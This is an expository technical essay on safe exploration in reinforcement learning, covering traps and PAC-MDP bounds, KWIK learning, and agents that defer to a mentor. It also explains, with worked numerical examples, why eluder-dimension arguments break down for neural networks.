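A harmless action can lead to more bad steps than a trap. Suppose instead that the unknown action gives no reward and returns the agent to where it was, and that the learners need 185 observations before they stop refusing to predict. The agent wastes 185 steps and then receives a reward of 0.5 on every step forever. With ε = 1, all but the last two of the wasted steps are bad, because a delay of one or two steps reduces the agent's value by less than 1. This agent therefore has 183 bad steps, compared with one for the agent in the trap, which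 never receives any more reward.

A different PAC-MDP agent wouldn't avoid the trap either. Suppose a twin environment is identical except that the unknown action leads to a state with a reward of 1 at every step forever. Trying the action there is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that never tried it would be 4 below the optimum at every step, and its number of bad steps would grow without limit. To be PAC-MDP in the twin environment, an agent must therefore try the action fairly soon with high probability. Until it does, it cannot tell the two environments apart, so it is just as likely to try the action in the one with the trap.

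The algorithms' inventors knew about this problem. Kearns and Singh explain that an agent judged by its average reward can recover from its "youthful mistakes", because early losses matter less as the run gets longer. Discounting gives early rewards the most weight, so there they ask only for a near-optimal policy from the state the agent has reached. Brafman and Tennenholtz argue that an agent without prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the right action the first time, and that it can learn to act well only in states it can visit many times. They consider their results interesting mainly for environments where every state can be reached from every other.

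### Trying everything

Ergodicity is the assumption that an agent can always get back to every state. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) object that this assumes away real danger by making every mistake recoverable, and they ask what happens to an exploring agent without it. Their agents face any environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, a much larger class than finite MDPs. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, its value gets arbitrarily close to the best possible value from its current position, even if that position is a trap.

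The theorem by Cohen and colleagues requires the No Heaven Assumption. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's value in the true environment must not approach 1, as it would if the agent received nearly the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either make it happen or lose the ability to make it happen. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A person or an autopilot that could not possibly cause its own destruction would have lost most of its normal abilities.

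The proof works like the comparison with the twin environment. Suppose the agent has endless opportunities to try some course of action but tries it only 50 times. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the 51st attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's observations are the same in both, so it would never make the 51st attempt in the other environment and would remain far below the optimum there. An asymptotically optimal agent must do well in both environments, so it can't stop after 50 attempts. The same argument applies to any finite number, so the agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

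If one of those courses destroys the agent with probability at least 0.001 per attempt, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents whose shortfall from the optimum vanishes only on average.

Neither theorem covers KWIK-Rmax. An asymptotically optimal agent can never stop exploring because its environment might change at any time, whereas KWIK-Rmax assumes a fixed MDP and explores only a bounded number of times. If an action leads to a trap with probability 0.001 and the agent tries it 185 times, the agent has an 83% chance of surviving. If it survives, it will have seen no sign of the trap, so its learner will estimate the risk as zero. That estimate is accurate enough if the learner is allowed an error of 0.1, so the agent will treat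 the action as known.

An agent can also weigh what it might learn against what it might lose. Cohen and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9 in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to it always giving 0. Values here are averages per step, so staying with the first action has a value of 0.5. Trying the second action once at the start has a value of 0.5875, because there is a 25% chance that it already gives 1. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to at least 102/103. Trying it again then has a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring.

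This is the behaviour of a Bayesian agent, which plans by averaging over the environments it considers possible. Such an agent may stop exploring before it has found the best policy, so it loses the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given what the guarantee leads to. But the agent in their example stops only because it expects too little from another attempt. If its prior had made the unknown action look promising enough, it would have kept trying it, whether or not there was a trap.

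In the example with the trap, the KWIK learner did everything its definition requires. It had no basis for predicting the outcome of the untried action, so it refused to predict. The agent came to harm because step 2 of KWIK-Rmax replaces a refusal with a value of 10. If a designer changed that value to 0, the same learner would still refuse to predict the action's outcome, but the agent would never take the action. It would collect a reward of 0.5 forever, even in the twin environment, where the action leads to twice that reward. A KWIK guarantee therefore ensures that the learner recognises its ignorance, but not that the agent is cautious about it.

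## An agent that asks for help or holds back when it does not know

A designer could also have the learner ask for help when it would otherwise refuse to answer. This interests alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) seek guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes" and cite KWIK as a precedent. KWIK's guarantee is slightly different because it rules out inaccurate answers from the start but allows requests for help at any time.

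The agenda's first problem is inductive ambiguity identification: noticing when the training data leave the answer open, and asking a person only then. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with a parable. An army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but every Soviet tank in the training photographs is in sunshine and every American one is under cloud, so the network learns to tell sunny pictures from cloudy ones. A KWIK learner with both rules in its hypothesis class, one about brightness and one about tanks, would refuse to classify a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, because the two rules classify it differently. If its class contained only rules about brightness, it would misclassify the tank instead of refusing. The outline of MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk for a general audience, also lists KWIK learning as the first technical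 topic under this problem.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss nearly the same problem under the name of robustness to distributional change. They cite Li and colleagues' KWIK paper for assuming a model family that contains the truth, and object that in practice the family often doesn't contain it. They argue that even using the class of all computer programs would not fully solve this, because finite data only lets a learner choose among programs up to a certain length, and the true one may be longer. They also point out that R-max does not try to avoid dangerous situations when it explores. Later researchers built agents that do, with proofs, by giving them a mentor.

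### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent that assigns a prior probability to every world-model in a countable set, which could include every environment that a computer can simulate. A world-model may depend on the agent's whole history, so the agent doesn't need to recognise states or assume that it can return to them. The agent also has a prior over the mentor's possible policies.

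1. It updates both sets of probabilities on what it has observed.
2. It takes world-models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until together they cover more than a share β of the total. With β = 0.95, they cover more than 95%.
3. It works out how well each policy would do in the worst of these worlds, and picks the policy for which this worst case is best. The value of that worst case is the agent's pessimistic value.
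4. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value of that policy in that world.
5. If this value exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

In a variant of the earlier trap example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. An untried action leads to a state that gives either 0.1 or 1 at every step forever, and the agent considers the two equally likely. With β = 0.95, the agent has to consider both possibilities, so the untried action's worst case is 0.1 per step and the agent prefers the familiar action. R-max would have tried the new action immediately.

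Suppose the agent also thinks the mentor is equally likely to choose either action, and that the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2. The agent draws the good world with probability 1/2 and the adventurous mentor with probability 1/2. When it draws both, the mentor would earn 1 rather than 0.5, and this gain of 0.5 exceeds the margin a quarter of the time. The agent therefore defers with probability 1/16 per step. If the mentor then takes the familiar action, the agent concludes that the mentor is cautious and never defers again. If the mentor takes the new action, both learn where it leads.

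Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's or exceeds it, and the probability of deferring approaches zero. This guarantee is weaker than a KWIK bound because the total number of deferrals can still grow without limit. For example, an agent that deferred with probability 1/√t at step t would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and would never stop asking.

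### Leaving every first time to the mentor

The safety theorem covers a very broad class of events that have never happened before. For any such event, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it if β is close enough to 1. Either the mentor takes the action that causes it, or it doesn't happen. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even think of it in advance.

The proof uses a copy of the true world that behaves identically until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. Before the event, both worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the copy less probable relative to the true world. If the copy is among the worlds the agent considers, any plan that immediately causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will then choose another plan, or defer to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

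The copy could drop out of consideration if misleading observations made the true world, and the copy with it, look very improbable. For a Bayesian whose prior includes the truth, the chance that its probability ever falls to 1/c of its initial value is at most 1/c. From this, Cohen and Hutter get

P(the agent itself causes the event first) ≤ (1 − β)/w

where w is the prior probability of the copy. If the true world has a prior probability of 1% and the copy is a thousand times less probable, w is 0.00001. Keeping the risk below 1% then requires β = 0.9999999. If the mentor acts alone for a while first, and the agent comes to consider the true world 50% likely before it takes over, β = 0.999995 is enough.

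A designer can't do this calculation for a real agent, because it requires the prior probability of a world that nobody can identify. Also, for any fixed β, some events are so complicated that their copies have a prior probability below 1 − β, and the bound guarantees nothing about those events.

The theorem also requires the prior to include the true world, so the agent still needs realizability, though its class is much larger than any KWIK learner's. The prior must also include the pessimistic copies. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by admitting every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and by restricting the theorem to events that a program can detect from the agent's history within similar limits. The mentor's policy must have a positive prior probability, and true rewards must stay above some positive minimum.

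Such a large class makes the agent hard to compute, because it has to update the probabilities of infinitely many programs and find the policy with the best worst case among all possible policies. Cohen and Hutter describe it as an idealised agent that is tractable only for very simple classes, and hope that it will inspire approximations. They also give no finite bound on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

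Another limit is that the theorem covers only the step that completes the event. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads pays 1 while tails pays 0.5. The agent learns that heads pays more, so in the long run heads comes up more than half the time. Suppose the event is that an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices are biased towards heads. A mentor acting alone would probably never cause it, but with the agent involved it happens with probability 1, whatever β is. The safety theorem still holds, so for β close to 1 it must usually be the mentor whose choice finally convinces the observer. An agent could similarly set up a dangerous event that an unsuspecting mentor then completes.

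### Asking about inputs unlike earlier ones

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian inference because it requires a lot of computation. In each of T rounds, their agent receives an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows the action their own fixed policy would take. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe (any irreparable harm) in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

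The objective is the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. Learning theorists usually add payoffs instead, which can hide a serious risk. An agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds has an average payoff of 0.999, but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Regret in this model is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

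To decide when to ask, the agent must infer something about new inputs from old ones. It can do this under an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor chose some action for an earlier input x′, then the risk of using that action for the current input x exceeds the risk of the mentor's own choice for x by at most L‖x − x′‖, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs and L is a constant.

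Even with this assumption, catastrophe can be almost certain if the agent seldom asks for help. Suppose that L = 1, T is a million, and the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, an interval divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk, and a coin toss decides which. The mentor always takes that action. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to 0.00005 in the middle. The agent can't use what it learns about one section to choose in another. If it asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. It then takes the risky action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 0.000025 each time, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

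Plaut and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than T. The number of sections must grow faster than the number of questions, so that most sections stay unexplored. It must also grow more slowly than T, or each wrong guess would carry too little risk. As T grows, the regret goes to 1.

This construction needs a mentor whose policy can switch back and forth in ever more places. The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the inputs are smooth, meaning that an adversary chooses only the probability distribution from which each input is drawn and cannot concentrate it too heavily on a small region.

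The agent combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a test of whether the input is familiar.

1. The learning algorithm proposes an action, based on which policies in the class have agreed with the mentor so far.
2. The agent finds the nearest recorded input for which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If this input is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and records the input and the action.
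4. Otherwise the agent takes the proposed action. It also asks in a small random share of rounds, to give the learning algorithm feedback.

Step 2 makes familiarity depend on the proposed action as well as the input. Suppose a medical system has seen its mentor wait when a spot on an X-ray measured 3 mm and order a biopsy when one measured 8 mm, and it asks for help when the nearest example is more than 0.5 mm away. The next spot measures 3.2 mm. If the algorithm proposes waiting, the nearest example of waiting is 0.2 mm away, so the system goes ahead. If it proposes a biopsy for the same spot, the nearest example of a biopsy is 4.8 mm away, so the system asks.

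### How fast the risk and the questions shrink

The guarantee comes from multiplying a limit on the number of mistakes by a limit on the loss from each. Suppose inputs are single numbers, L is 1, T is a million and the policy class has a Littlestone dimension of 1, so that a learner corrected in every round would make at most one mistake. Under the settings in the sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent asks its random questions in 3.2% of rounds, so it may repeat its mistake about 32 times, on average, before a question exposes it.

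The familiarity test limits how much each of these mistakes adds to the risk of catastrophe. The threshold is 0.001, so the agent only takes an action that the mentor chose for an input at most 0.001 away, and each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk. In total, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about 3.2 percentage points below the mentor's. With a trillion rounds, the agent could make 1,000 mistakes, but each would add at most a millionth, for a total of at most 0.1 percentage points.

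If inputs have n dimensions, and L and the Littlestone dimension are still 1, the share of random questions and the limit on the added risk are both T^(−1/(2n+2)). The agent also asks about unfamiliar inputs, but the number of these questions grows more slowly.

| Dimensions of the input | Share of random questions, and limit on added risk, for a million rounds | Rounds needed to bring both down to 1% |
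|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The original algorithm has the same problem, with slightly different exponents. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that both quantities barely improve when n is large, because the number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

Unlike a KWIK learner, this agent is allowed to make mistakes, but only ones that do little harm. Local generalisation makes this possible. Without it, any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that it can't do that in general without asking too often, even if the inputs are smooth and the policy class has a finite VC dimension.

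### When a mistake changes everything afterwards

The sequel extends the result to agents that must do something useful as well as avoid catastrophe. It covers MDPs in which some actions are irreversible, the agent gets only one run, and there may be infinitely many states. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when each starts from the same state and acts for T steps. The PAC-MDP standard counted falling into the earlier trap as a single bad step. Here, if the mentor ends up in a state that gives a reward of 1 forever and the agent in one that gives 0, the agent's regret is T − 1.

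No agent could keep this regret low on its own, because it can't tell the trap from the rewarding alternative until it has acted. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and an agent can solve it by asking a good mentor a single question.

The same algorithm works unchanged in this setting. The agent never sees payoffs, so they can't influence its behaviour, and the catastrophe guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving between states. The guarantee then limits how far the agent's chances of being in any set of states can drift from the mentor's. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret is at most T + 1 times the limit on added risk. In the one-dimensional example, that is about 32,000 out of a possible million. This is an average over possible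 runs, so it could mean that 3 runs in 100 lose almost everything and the rest lose nothing.

To their knowledge, this is the first guarantee for such environments with infinitely many states in which average regret per step goes to zero. It still requires smooth inputs or a finite Littlestone dimension, and local generalisation must now also hold for the transition probabilities. Realizability applies to the mentor rather than the world, so the agent needs a class that contains the mentor's policy but does not need a model of what its actions do.

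An earlier paper, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), bounds the regret of an agent that can fall into traps and occasionally delegates an action to an advisor, who plays the part of the mentor. The agent samples from its posterior over possible environments, and a separate subroutine decides which actions to delegate. The analysis requires finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to set the parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

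Kosoy's agent can eventually ask about every state because there are finitely many, so it needs no measure of similarity and avoids the exponential dependence on dimension. Plaut and colleagues explain that it can also outperform its mentor. It approaches optimal reward as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Their own agent learns only by watching the mentor and never sees rewards, so it has no way to try to outperform the mentor.

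### Objections to relying on a mentor

All these guarantees are only as good as the mentor. If a mentor has a 0.01% risk of causing a catastrophe in each round, the mentor's chance of getting through a million rounds without one is practically zero, so an agent that caused a catastrophe in the first round would have almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. Their bounds also show how quickly the agent's record can fall behind the mentor's, which is still informative over shorter periods.

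Cohen and Hutter add that it matters whether the mentor chooses the actions or only supervises the agent. A supervisor may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, but would be very unlikely to stumble into that sequence when choosing the actions. This is a reason to let the mentor act instead of approving the agent's plans, although doing so doesn't help with events that the agent's earlier actions have already made possible.

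Slow help is a harder problem, because in both models the mentor responds within the same step. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres if its driver needs five seconds to take over. Amodei and colleagues raise this objection and note that an agent also needs something safe to do while it waits. They discuss a partial remedy, which is to keep the agent where a trusted policy can still rescue it, as when a drone dives only if it has time to pull out. This requires a reliable model of which situations are recoverable, and neither proof provides one.

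The agent may also need to ask too often at first, as the table suggests. The plant with 30 on-off readings and one dangerous combination is an extreme case. Two different combinations are always at least 1 apart, and the threshold is always below 1, so the agent asks about every new combination, as a KWIK learner would. Questions still become a vanishing share of all rounds, but only after the agent has asked about all billion combinations. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded mentor decisions before it starts, which could greatly reduce the questions. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first. Both proposals reduce interruptions more than the mentor's work, since somebody still has to make those early decisions.

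An agent that only holds back may never learn that an option is safe. Both kinds of agent rely on the mentor to try it first. In the example with two actions, if a cautious mentor takes the familiar action once, the pessimistic agent will take it forever, even if the other action would have given twice the reward. This is consistent with the theorems, because they compare the agent with the mentor. The safety theorem also applies to harmless events as well as harmful ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic cleaning robot would not open a particular cupboard until the mentor had opened it.

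An agent may have safer ways to learn about an option than trying it. Amodei and colleagues point out that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book about them instead of a tiger, and they suggest that uncertain agents could run low-stakes experiments. Plaut and colleagues would like to study agents that learn from bad experiences short of catastrophe, as a person becomes more careful about food after being ill. Their current model doesn't include either kind of learning.

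### Who decides what is similar

The agent that asks about unfamiliar inputs needs to know exactly how far each new input is from the relevant earlier ones, though it doesn't need to know L or how to describe its situation as a list of numbers. The distances also have to reflect risk. If the danger of a spot on an X-ray rose sharply at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would still put spots of 2.9 mm and 3.1 mm close together. Plaut and colleagues answer that a better description would place them far apart, but whoever constructs it has to know about the jump already or find a method that discovers it.

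A state description can also omit something that matters. The driving agent's list of states left out the weather, so the icy bend is at distance zero from the dry one, and this test wouldn't make the agent ask for help either. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the agent observes the full state.

Plaut and colleagues compare their requirement to a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which they describe as a major open problem. Their theorem shows what an agent could achieve if it could already recognise unfamiliar situations. The pessimistic agent needs no measure of distance because its world-models determine which differences matter, but nobody can run it with a large enough class of world-models to rely on this. A practical agent would probably have to use a neural network to judge similarity.

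## A single artificial neuron: where the proof breaks for neural networks

Neural networks do not work as a KWIK learner's hypothesis class, even when the network is a single artificial neuron. If they did, one system could interpret images or sensor readings and still refuse to answer when the data left the answer open. An artificial neuron multiplies each entry of its input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

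Suppose an input x has n entries, each +1 or −1. Take a neuron whose weights w are also all +1 or −1, with a bias of −(n − 1). Its output is

max(0, w·x − n + 1)

If x = w, every product is 1, so w·x = n and the neuron outputs 1. Each entry where x differs from w lowers the sum by 2, so a single difference lowers the ReLU's input from 1 to −1, and the neuron outputs 0. With w = (+1, −1, +1), for example, the input (+1, −1, +1) gives 3 − 2 = 1, and (+1, +1, +1) gives 1 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU replaces with 0.

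This neuron responds to only one of the 2^n possible inputs, and changing w changes which one. Single neurons therefore include all the singletons, so a KWIK learner for them may have to refuse 2^n − 1 times, or 1,073,741,823 times for n = 30. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784 and the number of refusals could reach about 10^236. Larger networks are no easier to learn, because a network can compute the same function as one of its neurons by giving the others zero weight.

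Without the ReLU, the neuron would be a linear function with 30 weights and a bias. A learner that sees exact outcomes would need at most 31 refusals to learn it, because each outcome gives an equation for the weights and bias. With the ReLU, the neuron outputs 0 for almost every input, and a 0 shows only that the sum wasn't positive.

Some networks use a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies a negative sum by a small number such as 0.01 instead of replacing it with 0. A learner can reverse that step and recover the sum, so 31 refusals are enough again (although noise of 0.1 in the outcome can become an error of 10 in the sum). This works for one neuron but not for two, since for any sum z

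leaky(z) + 0.01·leaky(−z) = 0.9999·max(0, z)

Two leaky neurons can therefore compute the same function as one ordinary ReLU neuron, so the single exceptions are possible again. Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) use this fact in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* to extend their negative results to two-layer leaky networks.

### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy, in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, introduced a general measure of how long a learner can remain in doubt about a function from a given class. They imagine a politician who wants to hide her true position from reporters but must tell them something each time that doesn't clearly follow from her earlier statements. The eluder dimension measures how long she can continue before they work out her position.

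An input x is ε-dependent on earlier inputs x₁, …, x_m if any two functions f and g in the class that satisfy

√((f(x₁) − g(x₁))² + … + (f(x_m) − g(x_m))²) ≤ ε

also satisfy f(x) − g(x) ≤ ε. In other words, functions that nearly agree on the earlier inputs must nearly agree on x. Otherwise x is ε-independent of them. The ε-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of all those before it.

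At ε = 0 this becomes the version-space test. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant in which one of the two functions is always the true one. If there is no noise and every answer must be exactly right, this variant equals the KWIK bound. Whenever a version-space learner refuses, some surviving hypothesis differs from the true function on the new input but matches it on every input the learner refused before. So the refused inputs form the kind of sequence the dimension measures. Conversely, an adversary can show the learner the longest such sequence, and the learner must refuse on every input in it.

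At ε = 0, the eluder dimension is d for linear functions with d weights and N − 1 for singletons on N inputs. (Russo and Van Roy give N for singletons, but after N − 1 negative outcomes the learner knows where the exception is.) The VC dimension of the singletons is only 1. Russo and Van Roy explain the gap by noting that observing one input could settle all the others, if it happened to be the exception, but the eluder dimension is small only if observations are certain to be informative.

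The measure also covers noisy outcomes. Suppose a learner keeps every hypothesis whose predictions on the recorded inputs are close enough to those of the least-squares fit, and refuses when the highest and lowest remaining predictions for a new input differ by more than ε. A result in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) then limits its refusals to

(4β/ε² + 1) × the ε-eluder dimension

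where β sets how close is close enough. For a list of 1,000 hypotheses with yes-or-no outcomes, ε = 0.2 and a 5% chance of failure, the first factor is about 2,120. For linear functions, β and the dimension both grow roughly in proportion to d, which gives on the order of d²/ε² refusals, ignoring logarithms. This improves on the d³/ε⁴ of Strehl and Littman's analysis. The eluder dimension can therefore yield good guarantees for classes where it is small.

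Li, Foster and colleagues also show that the eluder dimension of a class of yes-or-no functions is infinite if and only if the class contains unlimited numbers of singletons (an infinite star number) or arbitrarily long chains of thresholds. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same equivalence for classes of policies. The class of neurons that output "yes" when their sum is positive and "no" otherwise contains both if the inputs are real numbers, so it has no finite KWIK bound.

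### Exceptions in every direction

The neuron above had to separate only the corners of a cube. For real-valued inputs, Li, Foster and colleagues limit the neuron's weights and bias to a combined length of R, and prove that its eluder dimension is still at least (R/4ε)^(d/2), where d is the number of input entries. Their proof uses the neuron max(0, u·x − (1 − h)), where u is a vector of length 1. It outputs h at x = u. For any other vector v of length 1, it outputs 0 as long as u·v is at most 1 − h, which only requires v to point in a sufficiently different direction. The number of possible exceptions is then the number of directions that fit on a sphere while staying this far apart. For R = 2 that is at least (1/2h)^(d/2). (A sphere's surface has only d − 1 dimensions, so for very small h the exponent should be (d − 1)/2. The figures in the table hold either way.)

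| Input entries | Possible exceptions of height 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | at least 3,125 |
| 20 | at least 9.8 million |
| 100 | at least 9 × 10³⁴ |

A learner that is allowed an error of 0.05 could answer 0.05 everywhere and ignore these exceptions, but one that must be any more accurate than that has to check every direction.

Dong and colleagues independently proved that the eluder dimension of such networks is exponential in d, and they state a steeper bound, on the order of ε^(−(d−1)). *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) proposes a different measure that never exceeds the eluder dimension, but the paper's upper bound on this measure for ReLU neurons, (4/√ε)^d, is also exponential in d.

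Some complicated classes don't have this problem. A parity function multiplies together some of the entries of a ±1 input, so changing any one of those entries reverses its output. Li, Foster and colleagues show that representing all the parities as linear functions of fixed features takes at least about 2^(d/2) features, yet their eluder dimension is at most d. A learner can treat each observation of a parity as one linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. So neurons are hard to learn without guessing because they can be flat almost everywhere and still take a different value somewhere.

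### Looking for exceptions that do not exist

An agent that explores whatever it doesn't know has the same problem. Dong and colleagues consider an agent that picks a direction in d dimensions and receives a noiseless reward. If the reward comes from a single neuron with a narrow peak, any algorithm needs a number of attempts exponential in d to find the best direction, as in the example of the safe with 20 switches.

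Their next result concerns an agent that assumes too little. The true reward is linear, but the agent allows for any two-layer network with d neurons. Like R-max, the agent is optimistic, so it always picks the direction with the highest reward under any network that fits its data. Some such network always has a peak in a direction the agent hasn't tried. The agent tries that direction, finds only the linear reward, and rules out a tiny fraction of the networks. This can continue for exponentially many steps, whereas an agent that knew the reward was linear would need only d observations.

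Dong and colleagues therefore set a weaker goal. Their algorithm, ViOlin, looks for a local maximum, a direction that no small change would improve. For two-layer networks, its total shortfall from an approximate local maximum grows only like T^(3/4) over T rounds. The guarantee requires realizability, smooth reward functions and rewards without noise. Even under these conditions, the agent can miss the exception, because where the reward is flat at zero, no small change improves it, so every direction counts as a local maximum and the agent can stop there.

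### Networks that fit anything

Networks in use have millions of neurons or more, which makes the version-space test even less informative. On ±1 inputs, m neurons of the kind described above can reproduce any m outcomes, because each neuron can fit the outcome for one input. With one more neuron, the network can also output any value on any input the learner hasn't seen.

Three spare neurons do the same for real-valued inputs. Let z be the distance of an input from the new one along some chosen direction. The combination

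max(0, z + s) − 2·max(0, z) + max(0, z − s)

is s at z = 0 and falls to 0 on both sides within a distance of s. With a suitable direction and a small enough s, this ridge passes through the new input and misses every recorded one. The learner can multiply it by any number, so networks that fit all the data perfectly disagree without limit about the new input, even if it is almost identical to one on record. A KWIK learner for such a class is the memorising learner from the bar, and real images practically never repeat exactly.

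Practical networks have this capacity. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels of 50,000 small photographs with random ones. Standard image networks still learned to reproduce the training labels perfectly, though they could do no better than chance on new photographs.

### The cost of checking for disagreement

In a smaller network, the data might settle some answers, but finding out which can be very hard. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1992) studied a network of three neurons, each with a yes-or-no output, in which two feed the third. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

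A learner that could quickly tell which outputs its data still allowed could also quickly solve Blum and Rivest's problem. It would add the examples one at a time, each time checking whether some network that fits the earlier examples also gives the next label. Some network fits all the examples exactly when every check succeeds. This takes m checks for m examples, so the checks must be about as hard as that problem.

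For a single neuron with a yes-or-no output, the check is easy because each example gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy. For inputs that keep a minimum distance from the boundary, Sayedi and colleagues give a learner that also decides when to guess. It bases this decision on the share of the remaining weight vectors that predicts each answer, which it estimates by random sampling.

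The two obstacles affect networks of different sizes. If the networks are large enough, it is easy to find two that fit the data but disagree on a new input. This is true of every new input, so the learner would always refuse to predict. Disagreement between small networks would be informative, but searching for it can take exponential time. A learner may refuse whenever the search runs out of time, which keeps its predictions accurate but removes the guaranteed limit on how often it refuses.

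### What training contributes

The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels classified most new photographs correctly when trained on the true labels instead. The hypothesis class was the same both times, so its size can't explain this success. Many networks fit the data, and part of the explanation must be which of them the training process finds.

The usual training method adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error on the examples. If a neuron outputs 0 on every training input, small changes to its weights have no effect on the error, so training leaves it unchanged. This applies to a neuron whose single exception is an input outside the training data. Training therefore doesn't tend to create an exception where there are no data, and random starting weights are very unlikely to contain one that matters. In the plant with 30 on-off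 readings, a network trained on harmless combinations would almost certainly classify the rest as harmless too, including the one that causes the accident.

A KWIK guarantee does not account for any of this because it allows for any network that fits the data to be the true function. Restricting the class to the networks that training is likely to produce would make the version space much smaller, but the guarantee would then require the true function to be one of those networks. This is the realizability assumption again, for a class that nobody can write down. One can sample from that class by training several networks from different random starts and compare their answers to detect unfamiliar inputs, but how well this works has to be tested by experiment.

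### Making the network linear

If training moves the weights only slightly, a network's output changes almost in proportion to each weight. Theorists can then replace the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights, called the neural tangent kernel approach. To approximate the output for an input x, they multiply each weight's change by the output's initial sensitivity to that weight, then add these products to the starting output. The sensitivities are fixed for each input, so the problem is again linear regression with one unknown per weight. Without noise, a network with a million weights then needs at most a million refusals, compared with more than a billion for one ordinary neuron with 30 inputs.

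The approximation achieves this by leaving functions out. No singleton is a weighted sum of other singletons, so a linear class with a million weights contains at most about a million of them. With n = 30, it lacks more than 99.9% of the singletons. If the true function is one of those missing, the learner has the wrong hypothesis class and can give a confident wrong answer, as the learner of θx did when the true function was x².

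Dong and colleagues discuss NeuralUCB, an exploration algorithm built on the same approximation. When the possible actions form a continuous range, its guarantee depends on an "effective dimension", and they conclude that this dimension must be exponential in d for their narrow peaks, because no algorithm can find those peaks quickly. The linear approximation also describes many practical networks poorly, because their weights move too far from their starting values during training.

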